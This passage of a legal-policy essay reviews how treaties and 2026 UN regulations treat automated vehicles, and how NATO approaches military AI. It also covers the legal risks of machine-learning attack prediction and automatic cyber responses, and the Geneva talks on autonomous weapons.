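Little criticism of the article has been published. A focus group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, argued that it could lead to undesirable outcomes and would influence what people expect of automated vehicles. When the group's chair presented its report, *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2022), to a UN working party, the representative of the carmakers' association OICA said its members took a different view. The chair replied that the criticism came from participants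 in the group's meetings and was not an ITU position.

### A new treaty, and new rules for the vehicles

The Global Forum also set up a group of experts to draft a separate legal instrument, and Smith wrote a paper for the effort in May 2022. UNECE's *Programme of work of the Group of Experts* (2022) gave the group until December 2022 to recommend a type of instrument and until May 2023 to draft a first set of provisions, but allowed for postponement. The United Nations' *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument* (2025) listed a meeting for 9 December 2025, two and a half years after the second deadline.

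States have moved faster on technical rules. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that deals with how vehicles are built, adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems. An AFP report published by CTV News describes two votes on identical sets of rules. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted on one set, all in favor. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted to add the other set to a 1998 agreement.

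Parties to the 1958 agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer whose car is approved in one country can sell it in the others without further checks. The 1998 agreement has no mutual recognition. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's delegate had already told a working party in January that China's national rules would build on the global text with additional and more detailed provisions.

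Under the new rules, a system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The manufacturer has to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, run an audited safety management system, monitor performance on the road and fit equipment that records safety data. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on this evidence than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so they can apply to vehicles without traditional driver controls.

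UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the regulation would enter into force in about a month. But the secretary of the working party behind the proposal told AFP that he expected January 2027, which is the safer date to plan around.

These regulations partly make up for the lack of a safety standard in Article 34 bis. The sponsors' memorandum names the 1958 and 1998 agreements as possible sources of the international rules that a system must satisfy. The regulations only partly solve the border problem, because mutual recognition lets a company sell an approved car abroad, but the car must still comply with each country's legislation on operating it.

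### Can widespread use make driverless cars lawful?

Smith suggests that the prevalence of automated driving "could eventually provide a strong argument for its lawfulness". The United States is a good test because it belongs only to the 1949 convention, so Article 34 bis does not apply to it. It also fits Smith's description of a state likely to read the driver requirements flexibly. In *Publications*, Smith summarizes his 2014 article as finding that a computer could "probably" drive a car legally there without real-time human supervision.

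Robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a human driver, are now a real business there. The AFP report cites an International Energy Agency estimate that the combined private fleets in the United States and China more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles in more than two dozen large cities. The agency expects 700,000 to three million robotaxis worldwide by 2035.

The parties' later practice counts in interpreting a treaty when it shows that they agree on a reading, but the United States is only one of about a hundred parties. Other governments' silence about its robotaxis is also weak evidence of agreement, because a taxi that never leaves Phoenix does not affect road users in their countries and gives them little reason to object.

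The votes of June 2026 are better evidence, because governments cast them deliberately. It would be odd for a state to help write safety rules for vehicles without driver controls if it believed that its treaty obligations banned them from the road. But a strict reader could reply that rules on how to build a vehicle are separate from rules on who may use it in traffic, and that a state might approve the design while expecting to change its traffic law later. That reader could add that parties to the 1968 convention thought an amendment worth adopting, which suggests that at least some of them saw the original wording as an obstacle.

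Smith's prediction is therefore plausible but has not yet come true. The case for it would be stronger if many parties to the 1949 convention allowed driverless services and explained publicly why the treaty permits them. The treaties have not stopped the technology in the United States, despite fears that they would.

### The company as the driver

Smith ends the essay with another way to think about the driver. The companies that develop automated driving systems will probably keep supervising them, updating their algorithms and maintaining their data after the cars are on the road. This combines the work of a designer and an operator, and in that sense Smith concludes that "automated vehicles will be driven by their companies".

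The idea is attractive in practice because the company can correct a software fault across its whole fleet, while a passenger who has only typed in an address can't. It fits less easily into the conventions, because the 1968 convention requires drivers to be physically and mentally fit to drive, which makes little sense for a corporation. The conventions also place duties on states, which then regulate drivers through national law. Smith suggests that a future instrument could address companies directly.

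Domestic lawmakers have partly done this. A 2017 Texas statute treated the owner of an automated driving system, which will often be a company, as the vehicle's operator when judging compliance with traffic law. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company responsible for how a self-driving vehicle behaves, without calling the company its driver. The 2026 UN regulations also do not redefine "driver", but they require the manufacturer to keep monitoring its system on the road, which is close to the continuing role that Smith described.

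## What did the symposium say about military AI and the use of force?

None of the four essays is about the law on the use of force, although Deeks lists it among the areas that AI is certain to change. Steven Hill's essay comes closest, discussing how NATO members could use AI together. Two of the contributors, Deeks and Murray, had already covered much of the subject of AI and the use of force in a separate 2018 article with Noam Lubell.

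### Why NATO had no AI policy in 2020

In *AI's Impact on Multilateral Military Cooperation* (2020), Hill reports that NATO had no agreed policy on AI and had barely begun to discuss one. It had held two informal workshops, in 2018 and 2019, and drawn up a "roadmap" for new technologies. In a disaster exercise in Serbia in October 2018, software searched aerial images for simulated victims.

He suggests two reasons for the slow start. States were already holding UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without further human action, and allies may not have wanted to repeat the debate in Brussels. Governments also hesitate to take a position on a new technology if doing so might constrain innovation or put those who obey the rules at a disadvantage.

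Meanwhile, individual allies were writing their own strategies. France's principles were respect for international law, sufficient human control, and the responsibility of human commanders. The US Department of Defense's principles required AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Hill points out that such strategies share some vocabulary, but that it is unclear whether the governments would agree on how to apply it to a specific military use.

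He gives no example, but one might be software that picks out vehicles as targets and gives an operator ten seconds to cancel each strike. An American official might call the system governable because the operator can stop it, while a French official might think ten seconds is too short for sufficient human control. Their governments could both sign a statement in favour of responsible AI and discover the disagreement only during a joint operation.

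Opinio Juris' *AI and Machine Learning Symposium* (2020), published two days after Hill's essay, also called for multinational discussion of how high-level principles apply in practice. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) quotes a similar warning from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that military coalitions will become less effective unless the United States and its allies coordinate "early and often".

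### How faster analysis could divide the allies

Hill says allies were less interested in autonomous weapons than in more ordinary uses of AI, and he discusses two. The first is intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. NATO collects more data from its own and its members' sensors than analysts can read, and software could search it for patterns. The second is cyber defence, in which software could repair weaknesses before an attack and recognise recurring threats across many networks. Deeks writes that the essay explains how NATO "has deployed" AI for both purposes, but Hill calls them potential applications. The only actual use he describes is the exercise in Serbia.

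His main fear is that AI will leave allies too little time to check the intelligence they act on. The North Atlantic Council, in which every ally has a seat, decides by consensus, so a single government can delay a decision until it is satisfied. Software might combine satellite images with intercepted messages and, within minutes, predict an imminent attack by a neighbouring state. If commanders wanted to respond at once, a government whose analysts hadn't seen the data would have to either accept a judgment it couldn't check or object and take the blame for the delay.

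Hill thinks allies could see such acceleration as a way to evade the council's political control or override consensus. They might also think it risks misunderstanding and escalation, and in an extreme case they might find it inconsistent with NATO's collective defence mandate. This could cause a backlash against military AI when the alliance wants to keep its technological edge over rivals such as China. He concludes that the underlying problem may be trust.

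AI could plausibly divide allies in this way, but Hill gives no case in which it has. Intelligence can also divide allies without AI, as American claims about Iraq's weapons did in 2003. Such a dispute would be harder to resolve if even the government that supplied the assessment could not explain how its AI had produced it.

### Can allies with different laws share data?

AI systems need large amounts of data, and Hill saw no agreed transatlantic approach to who owns it, who may share it and what the recipient may do with it. Existing arrangements mostly covered law enforcement.

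Hill proposes legal dialogue as the remedy, building on a NATO practice known as legal interoperability. The allies do not all belong to the same treaties. NATO expects each state in an operation to act lawfully under the rules that bind that state, and doesn't require them all to adopt one body of law. As a precedent, Hill cites an initiative to share evidence that soldiers collect on the battlefield, so that prosecutors can use it against foreign terrorist fighters. Allies reached consensus on it only after much discussion among lawyers.

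This encouraging precedent may not apply well to AI. Legal interoperability works best when each ally can follow its own rules for its own part of the job. A government can attach conditions to handing over a single item, such as a phone that soldiers find in a bomb-maker's house, but data used to train a shared model is much harder to keep separate. If one ally's courts later rule that it should never have supplied its surveillance records, the other allies may have to retrain the model or keep using one that a partner considers unlawful.

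### What NATO has agreed since

NATO's first AI strategy, adopted in October 2021, includes principles of responsible use, according to GCSP's *Responsible AI Symposium* (2023). The six principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. NATO also set up a Data and AI Review Board. According to CSIS's *Calibrating NATO’s Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, the board oversees responsible use across the alliance and serves as a forum for governments, companies and academics, which is close to the dialogue Hill wanted.

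The allies revised the strategy in July 2024. In 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. The system combines data from many sources for commanders, so it resembles Hill's first application.

It is harder to say whether the six principles settled the disagreements that Hill predicted. They share much of their vocabulary with the Pentagon's five, and Hill had warned about shared vocabulary. The best public evidence comes from the November 2026 talks on autonomous weapons. In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc 2026), which draws on Politico's reporting, two EU diplomats list the United States, the United Kingdom and Turkey among the states that resisted binding rules. Belgium wanted binding rules, France proposed a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany favoured an "international instrument". All six states are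 NATO members and had agreed that military AI must be lawful.

This shows that the principles did not produce a common position on whether the world needs new law. It is weaker evidence for Hill's prediction, which was about applying agreed principles to a particular system, because allies have good reasons to keep such disputes private. Military lawyers are still discussing the subject. In July 2026, two lawyers from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre and a professor at the University of Exeter introduced another collection of essays, *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Wobma, Tolppa and Mačák 2026).

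### How a prediction could lead to war

A central question in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray 2018) is whether a state may lawfully use force because software has predicted an attack. Hill does not ask this question.

The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Customary international law also requires the force to be necessary, meaning that no peaceful option would work, and proportionate to what is needed to defeat the attack or threat. (This test of necessity differs from the "necessary in a democratic society" test that Murray applies to facial recognition.) Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a state may strike first. Many accept that it may if an attack is imminent and leaves no time for deliberation. Some would also allow it to act in the "last feasible window of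 opportunity", even if the attack is not imminent.

Deeks and colleagues expect states to use machine learning at several points in this decision. Software could estimate how likely another state's preparations are to end in an attack. It could also help leaders compare the damage their state might suffer if it waits, the damage it would inflict if it struck in response to a false threat, and the damage the enemy would do in return. Other programs could suggest whether something short of force would work, or whether hitting a command centre would stop the attack more effectively than hitting a missile site.

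They think such tools could improve some decisions, because officials in fields such as health care already analyse false alarms and missed warnings in more detail than leaders seem to do before a war. But they are doubtful about using the tools to predict conventional attacks. Machine learning finds correlations in past cases, and the internationally recognised armed attacks since 1945 are relatively few and differ greatly. States also bluff, as Iraq did when it moved troops towards Kuwait in the 1990s, so the same troop movements may or may not lead to an invasion.

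Because attacks are rare, even a program that sounds highly accurate can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a program detects 90 per cent of real preparations for an attack and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of harmless crises. If one crisis in a hundred leads to an attack, a thousand crises will include ten real threats. The program will catch nine of them and raise about fifty false alarms among the other 990 crises, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms will be correct.

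The other dangers have more to do with people. Programmers have to turn "necessity" and "proportionality" into precise code, although governments disagree about what the words mean. Programmers may also build in their own state's preconceptions about a rival. Leaders may then defer to the result because they assume that a computer is objective, or because they fear ignoring a warning that proves correct. When one program's output feeds into the next, a small initial bias can grow. A president may still make the final decision, but only after software has determined how the threat appears and which options are available.

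### When software responds by itself

Human deliberation may be too slow in a cyber attack, so Deeks and colleagues think states will probably let some systems respond automatically. Most cyber defences in 2018 only protected themselves, for example by disconnecting from the network. A system that struck back would have to classify the incoming operation as an armed attack or something less serious, choose a type of response the law allows in that case, and keep that response within legal limits.

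*Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks 2018) borrows a scenario from a New York Times blog in which Estonian and Russian soldiers patrol their border, each side with an armed robot. An Estonian soldier trips and his rifle goes off, and the Russian robot records the shots. A human guard might see that the man had fallen. If the Russian robot treated the shots as an attack and fired, and the Estonian robot fired back, the two countries could be in an armed conflict before anyone had decided to start one.

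An enemy could also cause such a mistake deliberately. In one scenario in the article by Deeks and colleagues, an attacker takes over computers in a third country and uses them to provoke the victim's automatic defences. If the attack comes from the third country's power stations or other critical infrastructure, the victim's response will damage that infrastructure, and the third country will be more likely to retaliate. The attacker could add forged videos and fake communications to make the threat more convincing.

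Hill worries that software will put pressure on NATO's council to decide quickly. The problem would be more serious if one ally's system launched a counter-attack by itself, because the other allies could then face a war that the council had not discussed.

### The precautions they propose

Deeks and colleagues want states to first ask whether software can do the task and whether good enough data exists. If there have been too few armed attacks to learn from, a government may have to put off building a tool to predict them. States should also set acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives in advance, have developers work closely with international lawyers, and train officials not to trust the software too much.

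Leaders should also be able to see the basis for a warning. If a screen shows only a 90 per cent chance of attack, leaders have little to question. If it also lists troop movements, weapons stockpiles and the rival's past behaviour, they can add what they know and notice what is missing.

The proposal is stricter for automatic cyber defences, which should do only the minimum needed to halt an attack until a human can assess the situation. An alarm should sound if an exchange begins to escalate, and political and military leaders would have to approve any wider counter-offensive. This seems the most useful of their suggestions, because an engineer could build in the limit without first settling what proportionality means in every case. But it doesn't remove the risk of deception, since even a minimal response can hit the wrong country.

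The article is less clear about mistakes. Deeks and colleagues insist that a state is as responsible for its algorithms' acts as for those of its human agents, even if it didn't foresee them. They also say that a state must test such systems carefully and keep supervising them, but that an algorithm, like a person, may sometimes "get it wrong" without the state incurring legal responsibility. The two statements are compatible, because an act can be the state's without being unlawful. But the second leaves open whether a state is responsible when a carefully tested system strikes a country that was not attacking anyone, and that country will probably care little about how well the system was tested.

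### The talks on autonomous weapons

States have spent far more time on LAWS than on software that informs decisions to go to war. They negotiate on LAWS under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* dates the first serious discussions to 2014. Deeks described the negotiations in 2020 as "complicated, contentious, and inconclusive". A review conference in December 2021 ended without a conclusive agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*.

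By September 2026 a group of government experts had produced a report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed its description of LAWS, its statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, and its restrictions on systems that can't comply. The organisation, which campaigns for a treaty, also complained that Russia and the United States had weakened the text. It counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 contracting parties.

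The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal even if a majority supports it. When the next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Russia objected to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, as NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported. The International Committee of the Red Cross had wanted binding rules within a year. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, says around 100 countries supported binding rules and names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents.

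Successive drafts weakened the supporters' proposal, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. At the start of the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text referred only to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

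The parties finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which could be binding or optional, and the expert group is due to report in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it pessimistically, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

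Like the compromise on driverless cars, this wording lets governments that disagree accept the same text. But the road traffic amendment changed the law, while the Geneva decision only postpones the argument. ECDPM's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* notes that the United States and China refused to sign even a non-binding declaration at the February 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Spain.

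International humanitarian law already applies to every weapon in an armed conflict, so NPR went too far in concluding that weapons that use AI to make life-and-death decisions will remain "unregulated" for at least two years. The Red Cross's legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that commanders remain responsible for ensuring that force is used lawfully. The parties are arguing about whether those general rules are enough for machines that choose their own targets.

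An agreement in 2028 would still leave out most of what Deeks, Lubell and Murray wrote about. According to Stanciuc, the agreement is to deal with these weapons under international humanitarian law, which does not cover the decision to start a conflict. A government could comply fully with the agreement and still start a war because a computer had wrongly predicted an attack.
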